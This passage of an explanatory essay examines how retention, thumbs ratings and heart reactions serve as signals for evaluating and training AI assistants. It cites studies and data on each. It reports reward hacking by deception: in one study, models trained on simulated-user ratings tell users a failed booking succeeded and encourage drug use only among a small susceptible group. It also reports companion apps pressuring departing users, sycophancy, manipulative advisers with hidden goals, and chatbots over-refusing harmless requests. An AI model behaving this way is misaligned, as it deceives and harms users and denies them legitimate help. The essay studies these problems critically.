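Churn can rise even when a developer's own product hasn't changed, because users compare it with the alternatives. Egan and colleagues found that switching increased around major model releases. A study summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business seems to contradict this. Using app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, it found that big launches coincided with growth in the whole category and took few users directly from rivals. The findings probably differ because app-store data include people who use assistants for free. They can install a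 second app without having a reason to delete the first, while people who take out a second $20 subscription have a good reason to cancel one of them.

### QuitGPT and other reasons for leaving

On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, although the department had agreed to similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT.

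Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports estimates by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On Saturday, 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose 775% on Saturday.

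It is much less clear how many people left. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026) said the contract had cost OpenAI millions of customers in a weekend, but the percentage doesn't show that. A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, and the previous day's number is missing. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop anyone using the website. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026), the campaign claimed 1.5 million pledges to delete ChatGPT by 5 March, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. Even if everyone who pledged was a weekly user and kept the promise, they would make up only about 0.17% of weekly users. Tom's Guide's *The 'QuitGPT' movement gains steam* noted that the posts about cancelling could come from a vocal minority.

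The episode shows how politics can distort a test of quality. If OpenAI had released a new model on 27 February and compared retention in the weeks before and after, the model would have looked like a failure however good its answers were. Its app-store ratings would have looked bad too, because people were leaving one-star reviews in protest. In this case, anyone who read the reviews or the news would have known the reason.

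Most departures have less visible causes, and many have little to do with the quality of the AI's answers. A subscription may end because a card expires and the payment fails, or because a student has handed in a thesis. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, an employee may cancel a personal plan and keep using the product at work. Others switch to the free plan, which counts as churn among subscribers but not among active users. PYMNTS lists privacy among the few reasons people step back from generative AI.

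Price may matter more than any of these. Faisal reports an estimate by Egan and colleagues that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%. The estimate comes from an economic model rather than an actual price rise, so it may be well off. But if it is even roughly right, a small discount could easily hide a decline in quality.

### Delay and attribution

People often leave long after the event that made them want to. A subscriber who stops trusting an assistant the day after renewing has little reason to cancel for another month, and one on an annual plan may wait most of a year. Users complained about HH, the sycophantic update of April 2025, within days, but OpenAI withdrew it too soon for anyone to measure its effect on even weekly return rates.

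Long-run figures, by contrast, cover too many changes at once. The card data end in April 2026, so the people in the twelve-month figure had subscribed by April 2025. Over the next year, OpenAI withdrew HH, launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so we can't use a 45% retention rate among those subscribers to judge any one of those models.

Tracing a departure to a particular response is even harder. A subscriber might receive 300 responses in a month and cancel because one gave the wrong date for a visa application. The developer sees the responses and the cancellation but can't tell which response caused it, and if it marks all 300 as bad, it mislabels 299 of them.

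With enough users, some of these errors should average out, because harmless kinds of response also appear in the histories of people who stay. But people don't receive responses at random. Someone who has just lost a job may ask for help with unemployment benefits and cancel the same week to save money. Good answers about benefits would then appear to drive users away, and more data of the same kind would only increase confidence in that wrong conclusion.

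In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) built a model that predicted how often users would add a heart to an assistant's responses. They caution that some signals can be much harder to model, and give retention as an example because it is very long-term and not closely connected to particular responses.

### How many users a test needs

An A/B test compares whole versions of the product, so researchers don't have to trace departures to single responses. But the test needs a lot of users.

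Each user either stays or leaves. If the retention rate is $p$, the variance of that outcome is $p(1-p)$, which for 60% retention is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. With $n$ users in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ if $\delta$ is about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

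$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

To detect a change of half a percentage point from 60%, a developer therefore needs about 154,000 users in each group ($16 \times 0.24 / 0.005^2$). Half a point is worth detecting because it means 50,000 people for a product with 10 million subscribers. Detecting a quarter of a point takes four times as many users, about 614,000 per group.

Han and colleagues use the same kind of standard error for heart reactions, but they count every prompt as a separate trial, so one active user contributes many trials. For retention, a user who sends 500 messages in a month still provides only one outcome.

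Two groups of 154,000 would together be about 0.03% of the 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had in March 2026. A start-up with 100,000 users could put all of them into a test and still be likely to miss any difference smaller than about 0.9 percentage points. If the test found no change in retention, that would be weak evidence that a new version had no effect.

Even a large company can miss serious effects on a small share of its users. Suppose a new version lowers retention by ten percentage points among the 1% of users in crisis and changes nothing for anyone else. Overall retention falls by only a tenth of a point, and detecting that takes 3.84 million users per test group. If the developer can identify the users in crisis before the test, it needs only about 384 of them per test group. Choosing in advance which users to study therefore helps far more than adding users, although identifying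 people in crisis raises privacy questions.

### Release decisions and training rewards

All this makes retention more useful for deciding whether to release a version than for training one. In an A/B test, the developer assigns users to versions at random, so failed payment cards, finished theses and boycotts should affect both groups about equally. If QuitGPT had begun during a test, both groups would have lost users, and the difference between them would still mostly reflect the versions. The developer doesn't have to know why any particular person left. It also makes few release decisions, so it can wait some weeks for each.

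Reinforcement learning needs a quick score for each response. Han and colleagues trained their model for roughly 10,000 steps over one or two days, with 128 items in each batch and four candidate responses for each, which implies millions of scored responses. To score them by actual retention, Meta would have had to show each one to a user and wait. The paper counts a user as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first visit, so a single round of scoring would have taken up to two weeks.

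The alternative is a reward model that predicts from one response whether the user will return. Its training data would be histories like the visa applicant's, each with one outcome for hundreds of responses. It can learn something from such data, but it may mainly learn which topics and kinds of users are associated with staying. Han and colleagues instead trained on heart reactions, after checking that these correlated with retention, and left training on retention itself for future work.

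For release decisions, the main practical choice is how long to run the test. A two-week test can show whether people come back the next week, but not whether they will renew in three months. To learn that without delaying the launch, a developer can release the new version to almost everyone and keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old one for several months. That group gets an older model for longer, which may be unacceptable if the new version fixes a safety problem.

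## When people keep using an assistant that does not serve them

A developer can measure retention accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because people also stay with a product out of habit or because switching is a nuisance. In a simple model, this can lead the developer to choose the worse of two versions.

### Staying and benefiting

Suppose a subscriber decides each month whether to keep an assistant. Let $v$ be the considered benefit of another month, meaning what the user would say it was worth once they knew how things had turned out. Let $h$ be the pull of habit, $s$ the switching cost and $o$ the value of the best alternative, which might be a rival assistant, a friend or an evening off. The user stays if

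$$v + h + s > o$$

but the benefit of staying is only $v - o$. Here $h$ covers any pull that the user would not count as a benefit on reflection, so it includes the pleasure of flattery as well as routine.

A developer is testing two versions of its assistant. Users of either version have a switching cost of 1, and their best alternative is worth 5.

| | $v$ | $h$ | Margin for staying, $v+h+s-o$ | Benefit of staying, $v-o$ |
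|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 6 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Version B | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

Version B has the larger margin, so fewer of its users will leave after a bad month or a tempting offer from a rival. If the developer chooses the version with higher retention, it will release the one that makes its users worse off.

An A/B test doesn't solve this. Random assignment makes $s$ and $o$ about equal in the two groups, but the version itself produces $h$, so the test measures the combined change in $v$ and $h$.

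A developer learns more when a user leaves than when one stays. A user of version B could be losing almost 5 points a month and still stay, because $h + s = 5$. But a user who leaves must have $v$ below $o$, provided that $h$ and $s$ aren't negative. That user is better off elsewhere, although the reason may be that a rival improved.

Switching cost, unlike habit, is a real loss to the user. A user of version B who moved would lose 1 point once and gain 1 point a month, so they would break even after a month. Someone who needs an assistant for only two more weeks would be sensible to stay.

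The opposite mistake happens when a user leaves because the assistant has already helped them. Someone getting over a breakup might value the first month at 9 and the second at only 2, because there is little left to talk about. With no habit of using the assistant and a switching cost of 1, they cancel. The developer records a lost customer, though the user gained 4 points. An assistant that prolonged the same recovery to six months would have better retention.

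*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that users' distress fell after a single session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about their breakup, and stayed lower. When asked whether they would recommend it, they gave it 7.9 out of 10, against 5.8 in a comparison group that only filled in surveys. Users did not have to come back to get this benefit, so it would not have shown up in retention data, but it did show up in the recommendation scores.

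### Long sessions that users regret

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company can go wrong even if it only wants to make users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

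In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each person has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and the thoughtful self's preferences count as what the person really wants. The person looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, it gains nothing from further items. But each item also has a probability $p$, which they call "moreishness", of triggering the impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

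If an average item is worth $a$ to the thoughtful self, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, then for people who choose to visit,

$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{a-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each line comes from the part of the session the user wanted. The second comes from the overrun, which makes the session longer and the user worse off.

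With $a = 1.5$, $q = 0.8$ and no moreishness, the average session lasts 5 items and gives a utility of 2.5. Suppose a change to the product lengthens sessions to 6 items. If the new content holds the thoughtful self's interest for longer ($q$ rises to 0.83), utility rises to 3. If the new content is only more moreish ($p$ rises to 0.5), utility falls to 1.5. The company can't tell these two cases apart from session length alone.

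If the company keeps adding moreishness, sessions lengthen until they reach 7.5 items, at which point the user's utility is zero. With any more moreishness, the thoughtful self stops visiting, and use drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. The same is true in a second example, where moreish content is also more valuable, though there some moreishness can be good for the user.

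The model depends on the thoughtful self deciding whether to visit and correctly forecasting what a visit will be worth. If that is right, nobody would keep returning to a product that made them worse off on average, and version B would have no users. Return visits would then show that utility was above zero, but not by how much. Version B could keep users only if habit also affects the decision to return, or if people misjudge what a visit is worth.

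Kleinberg and colleagues had social media feeds in mind, and they assume that each item is independent of the others. An assistant's answers depend on what came before. The user also usually has to type something to continue, which gives the thoughtful self a chance to decide whether to go on. An assistant can weaken that protection by ending every answer with a tempting question. Similarly, OpenAI's testers found HH too eager to keep the conversation going.

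### Using the timing of return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) allow both a user's impulsive self and their thoughtful self, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2, to bring them back. They propose telling the two apart by how long their effects last. Clickbait might bring someone back the same evening, while videos that improve their skiing might keep bringing them back for weeks.

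In their model, a user has a basic rate of visiting, and every past session raises that rate for a while. (Statisticians call this a Hawkes process.) A session that took place a time $\tau$ ago adds

$$\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1\tau} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2\tau}$$

to the current rate. The first term is the effect of impulse and the second the effect of utility. The $\alpha$s measure how many further visits each effect produces, and the $\beta$s how quickly each fades. In most of the paper's simulations, $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. After one unit of time, the effect of impulse has fallen to about 2% of its initial strength, but the effect of utility is still at 37%.

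A company with a long enough record of when someone visited and what they saw can estimate both effects and recommend whatever scores well on utility. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the model is right, these estimates approach the true values as the data grow.

The method relies on impulse fading faster than utility. When Agarwal and colleagues made the two fade equally fast in a simulation, their estimates of what users found useful and what merely tempted users were very poor. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which people stay drawn to something that doesn't benefit them. They tested the method only on data generated from their own model, so the tests can't show whether real people behave as the model assumes.

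The proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before. This assumption fits assistants poorly, because one conversation often leads to the next. The man whose furious email started a quarrel with his manager came back most days that week because the quarrel was growing. The method could treat his visits as evidence of lasting utility. Someone who gets excellent help with a tax return once a year would leave hardly any pattern of visits to analyse.

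Agarwal and colleagues still expect return visits to be a better guide, on average, than clicks or viewing time, and they cite research that links utility to long-term retention. But they warn against simply maximising daily active users, because a strong enough impulse can bring people back every day. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo set a target for daily active users.

### What keeps a conversation going

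Developers have sometimes trained chatbots to prolong conversations. Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used signals from real conversations to train reward models to recognise captivating responses. They then used the best one to choose among responses from GPT-J 6B, a small language model, and user retention rose by more than 30%. They wanted the chatbot to be entertaining, and people looking for entertainment may want a long chat. But they judged success by conversation length and retention, and both can rise because of either $v$ or $h$.

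Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, provide better evidence that a product can keep people using it without benefiting them. Users often say goodbye before they leave, which gives the chatbot a chance to respond. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used GPT-4o to play the user in short conversations with six apps and say goodbye 200 times on each. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or the hint of a secret, to keep the user there, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can evidently work without such replies.

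De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pressure keeps people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. People who received an ordinary goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds, compared with 3.60 messages and 98 seconds for those told that the chatbot wanted to say "one more thing" before they went.

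In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the same reply made people more curious but no more likely to think that continuing would be enjoyable, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many users were just being polite to the chatbot.

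All this would look like success on a chart of session length, and surveys about leaving might not reveal the problem either. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. On a 100-point scale, a reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm scored 74, against 46 for a neutral goodbye. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, scored 43, which was not significantly different from neutral.

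These effects cover a minute or two of one conversation, and the intentions concern an imaginary app, so they don't show that such tactics bring people back the following week. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have very long sessions but lose a lot of users over time. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict this for a moreish product, but novelty wearing off would produce the same pattern.

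Flattery also seems to affect whether people want to return. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with an AI that was set either to endorse what they had done or not to. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI ended up more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

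As with HH, people liked the flattering version more and were more inclined to return to it, so comparing the two measures would not have exposed the problem.

Still, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation. They didn't ask people a month later whether they had made up with the other person or wished they had. Some participants may also have been right not to apologise. They brought their own conflicts, which no outsider had judged, whereas the other experiment used disputes in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong.

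### Heavy use and well-being

In early 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how people fare when they use ChatGPT a lot. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. It concentrated on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among these people, most showed hardly any signs of emotional use, while a small group showed them regularly. Researchers would therefore learn very little about the people most likely to be attached from an average over all users.

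Phang and colleagues also surveyed heavy voice users and a random sample of voice users, and received 4,076 responses. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey was a pop-up that people could ignore, and anyone who had already given up on ChatGPT would not have seen it.

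In the second study, a trial, researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed it. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic. They compared the groups on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

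Only the randomised comparisons can show cause and effect, and they showed little. The full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), states in its current abstract that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. Phang and colleagues had reported that voice users did better than text users, but only after adjusting for how long each person used the chatbot. Participants chose how long to use it after they were randomly assigned, so the adjusted comparison is no longer purely randomised.

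Regardless of their assigned condition, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, and the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was modest, at −0.22, so differences in use account for about 5% of the variation. It is unclear whether heavy use made people withdraw or whether something else that month, such as losing a job, led them both to withdraw and to talk to ChatGPT. People who socialised less at the start also went on to use it slightly more.

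Since every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it. On average, people were less lonely at the end than at the beginning, but that might have happened anyway.

Even without knowing whether ChatGPT was to blame, developers can see from the correlation that heavy use is poor evidence of well-being.

### Staying because others do

On social media, unlike in the cases so far, the value of the alternative, $o$, depends on what other people do, because leaving a platform that all your friends use can mean being left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this in experiments with college students who had real money at stake. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made users better off. Once the researchers counted the harm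 that a popular platform does to people who don't use it, the overall effect was negative. They also found that large shares of active users would prefer the platforms not to exist.

In the staying model, people can keep using a platform that does not serve them even without habit. Suppose the platform is worth 4 to each user. The best alternative is worth 5 if nobody uses the platform, but only 3 if everyone else does, because anyone who leaves misses out. When everyone else uses the platform, each person gains 1 by staying, so nobody wants to leave alone. If the platform disappeared, each would have 5 instead of 4.

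Asking users for their considered judgement can also miss this trap. If a developer asked these users a year later whether they had been right to stay, they would truthfully say yes. To discover the trap, the developer would have to ask whether they wished the product existed at all.

Assistants probably fit this pattern less well. An assistant doesn't explain a tax form any better because your friends use it too, and few people lose touch with friends by not having ChatGPT. Competitive pressure is a closer parallel. A student might use AI for her essays only because her classmates do and she doesn't want to fall behind, even though they would all learn more without it. Freelancers who have to match their rivals' prices could be in the same position.

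This kind of trap would involve assistants in general, so we could learn nothing about it from people switching between ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers could look for it by asking students how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a term if the rest of the class kept it, and how much if the whole class gave it up. If the second amount were much lower, or if students would pay for a class-wide ban, they would be using AI partly because others do. We can't infer their answers from the evidence on TikTok and Instagram.

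### When attachment is a benefit

Many people who use an assistant every day may be getting a lot out of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequent users want more money to give up generative AI than occasional users do. De Freitas and colleagues criticize companion apps, but they also cite earlier research in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness because people felt heard. If someone values that comfort on reflection, it belongs in $v$, no matter how attached they are. The disabled users in the #keep4o campaign made a similar argument about a model they relied on.

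Daily use of a companion chatbot also seems less habit-forming than critics might fear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Of those who answered a follow-up survey, 14 of 65 in the chatbot group (22%) had kept using the chatbot, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%) who had kept playing. However, these people hadn't sought out a companion, and those who do may form the habit more easily.

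Sometimes people have to keep using an assistant to benefit from it. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested chatbots that coached people to be more active over six weeks. Of the 18 people who dropped out, nine had last talked to an unempathetic version, six to a standard one and three to an empathetic one. With so few people, this split could easily be chance. If warmth did keep people in the programme, that might be good for their health, since exercise works only if people keep doing it. But the study found no clear sign that the empathetic version helped more, and people tended to rate it slightly lower for relieving stress.

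How much people use each chatbot may not even show which one they prefer. In *Collective Voice* (2025), people recovering from eating disorders tried two chatbots over ten days. The study found no significant link between how much they chatted and which chatbot they preferred, but it was small and could have missed a real link.

An experiment could help show whether people keep using an assistant because it benefits them or out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues mention studies in which researchers got people to stop using social media, and the participants seemed no less happy without it, and in some cases happier. A developer could pay a random group of willing heavy users to take a month off from its assistant, then ask how the month went and whether they wanted to go back. The break would have to last well beyond the first few days, when people may miss the assistant out of habit even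 if it didn't help them. The experiment would also have to exclude anyone who relies on the assistant in a crisis, though these may be the people the developer most needs to understand.

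## Thumbs and reactions as training rewards

Reinforcement learning can use thumbs and emoji reactions as a quick score for each response, which retention can't provide. Meta has published the most detailed account of training on this feedback.

### How Meta trained a model on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response and add a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, but Meta AI has enough users that the team could collect 100,000 examples.

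To test the link with long-term satisfaction, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in their second week, adjusting for differences such as how many prompts each person had sent. Users whose heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 1.08 times the odds of staying. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 40% of users normally stay, multiplying the odds by 1.08 raises that to about 42%, and multiplying them by 0.93 lowers it to about 38%. These differences are modest for such a large change in behaviour. If the ratio means hearts per response, 10 points is a hundred times the average rate.

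The team then trained a reward model on a million responses, labelling each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They over-sampled responses with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. About 85% of the time, the finished model scores a response with a heart higher than one without.

Many excellent responses are labeled 0 because nobody reacted to them. The reward model therefore learned which responses users give hearts to, and these are only some of the ones they find useful. Users gave hearts to encouraging messages, friendly goodbyes and factual answers they believed were correct. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style.

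As a check, they scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen when it A/B tested those versions. That is a strong correlation, but Meta hadn't trained any of the ten to get hearts. A score that predicts hearts well among such models can still become misleading once a model is trained to raise it.

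Finally, the team trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B. Each was trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, which came from expert annotators' choices, and 0.3 on a safety reward. Only the weight on hearts differed.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses, A/B test | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
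| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The larger rise is 280 extra hearts per million responses, so we can learn little from the test about what users thought of the other responses. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

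Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero, so only the gaps between them are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline. By the standard formula for converting score gaps into preferences, annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

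The model said "bye" more often because people tend to add a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and it kept doing so to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

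OpenAI's testers, by contrast, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going. So training on approval doesn't always make an assistant try to prolong conversations. Its effect depends partly on when in a conversation people react.

### Why a correlation with retention is not enough

Han and colleagues treat the correlation with retention as a reason to trust hearts. But habit or flattery can bring people back to a product and may also affect how they react to its responses.

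In the terms of the staying model, suppose that both reactions and return visits depend on $v + h$ (considered benefit plus the pull of habit or flattery), with some unrelated noise in each. Then

$$\text{Cov}(\text{reactions}, \text{return}) = \text{Var}(v+h)$$

If every user benefited equally, $v$ would not vary at all. Reactions would still predict who came back, entirely because of $h$.

Meta's regression also compares different people. Someone who already likes Meta AI may both add hearts and come back, whatever the responses are like. The A/B test avoids this problem, but its published results cover hearts and not retention, so they don't show that training on hearts made anyone more likely to return, let alone better off.

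To validate hearts as a training reward, Meta would need a measure that flattery doesn't also raise, such as users' considered judgement or experts' checks on a sample of answers that received hearts.

### What a thumbs-down can mean

Suppose three people press thumbs-down. The first asked how many painkillers she could safely take, and a pharmacist has just told her the assistant's answer was wrong. The second asked whether his café could survive on 40 customers a day, and the assistant correctly told him it would lose money. The third asked for help reading his girlfriend's private messages, and the assistant refused.

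A reward model trained on thumbs gets the same label in all three cases. If that label lowers the score of similar responses, the assistant will give fewer wrong doses, but also fewer honest forecasts and proper refusals. The developer should correct the dose and keep the refusal and the substance of the forecast, though the café owner may have had a fair complaint about how the assistant phrased it.

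Meta ran into the problem with refusals. Its heart model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely add a heart when an assistant turns them down. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. As the table shows, safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

However, users are often right to object to a refusal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. At one stage, the chatbots refused harmless requests in more than 20% of their responses on a test set drawn from user conversations. Discarding every thumbs-down on a refusal would have hidden this fault.

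A reaction may not concern the response it is attached to. Nie and colleagues found that reward models trained on user signals gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the clarifying question that preceded it. The resulting model favoured long answers over clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the answer good.

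The share of positive ratings also varied a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings well by recognising the type of use, without learning much about quality.

To interpret a thumbs-down, a reviewer who can judge the response has to look at it. For the painkiller question, the reviewer could be a pharmacist or an automated grader with access to reliable dosing information. Checking whether the answer was right is enough to stop training from punishing a correct one, even if the reviewer doesn't know why the user was unhappy.

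### Ratings before and after the consequences

Some people rate a conversation after acting on the assistant's advice, so their ratings can reflect how the advice turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that government agents are following them, declare that their partner is toxic, or write every word of their messages to an ex. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. They found the same pattern within different topics, so people rating personal conversations more generously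 than coding help doesn't fully explain it.

This doesn't show that the conversations did harm. Someone who asks for a difficult message to an ex may well press thumbs-up because the message is good. The researchers therefore looked separately at conversations with signs that a distortion had actually happened.

Ratings were well below average where the assistant had visibly distorted a user's value judgements or actions. Some users had sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

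The low ratings are partly a product of the method. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted actions, and someone who has just written that they regret following Claude's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The contrast with false beliefs still makes sense, because a person who continues to believe that agents are following them sees nothing to complain about. Ratings are therefore least useful for errors that users never discover.

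These distortions also seem rare, or at least rarely visible. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret taking advice never go back to the conversation to say so.

The ratings are also limited because each one covers a whole conversation and because nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less accommodating assistant. In its summary of the research, Anthropic adds that people are more likely to rate very good or very bad conversations, so the data probably contain too many of both.

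Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices between responses, would favour the same kind of behaviour. Anthropic had trained this model to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering responses, meaning ones that encourage any of the three kinds of distortion, and collected 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

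They had the preference model pick the best of $N$ responses, increasing $N$ each time. The share of disempowering responses among its picks would rise with $N$ if the model scored them higher than other responses, and fall if it scored them lower. The share hardly changed.

The preference model apparently hadn't learned the bias in the raw thumbs data, but it did little to protect users from disempowering responses either. The grader that identified those responses was unreliable, which could have hidden a weak preference. The result also comes from only one preference model at one company, and a reward model trained only on thumbs might behave quite differently.

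### Training on users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied what happens when thumbs are the main reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they gave better ratings when it did.

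Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding this in their ratings. The model learned to encourage drug use among that 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

This follows from how the average reward works. If $R_s$ is the average rating from susceptible users and $R_o$ the average from others, training tries to raise

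$$0.98\,R_o + 0.02\,R_s$$

When the model can use what users write to tell the two groups apart, it can raise $R_s$ without lowering $R_o$. Making the susceptible group smaller may slow learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the highest reward. The susceptible simulated users were easy to recognise at first because their profiles described them as gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed this clue.

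Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket. Instead, it learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

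The study used simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. It therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them. The Claude data suggest that some people do reward an assistant for confirming false beliefs.

### What later work has confirmed

Since then, an experiment with real people has supported part of the argument. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Training on such ratings would not discourage the manipulation, though the experiment doesn't show that such training would produce it.

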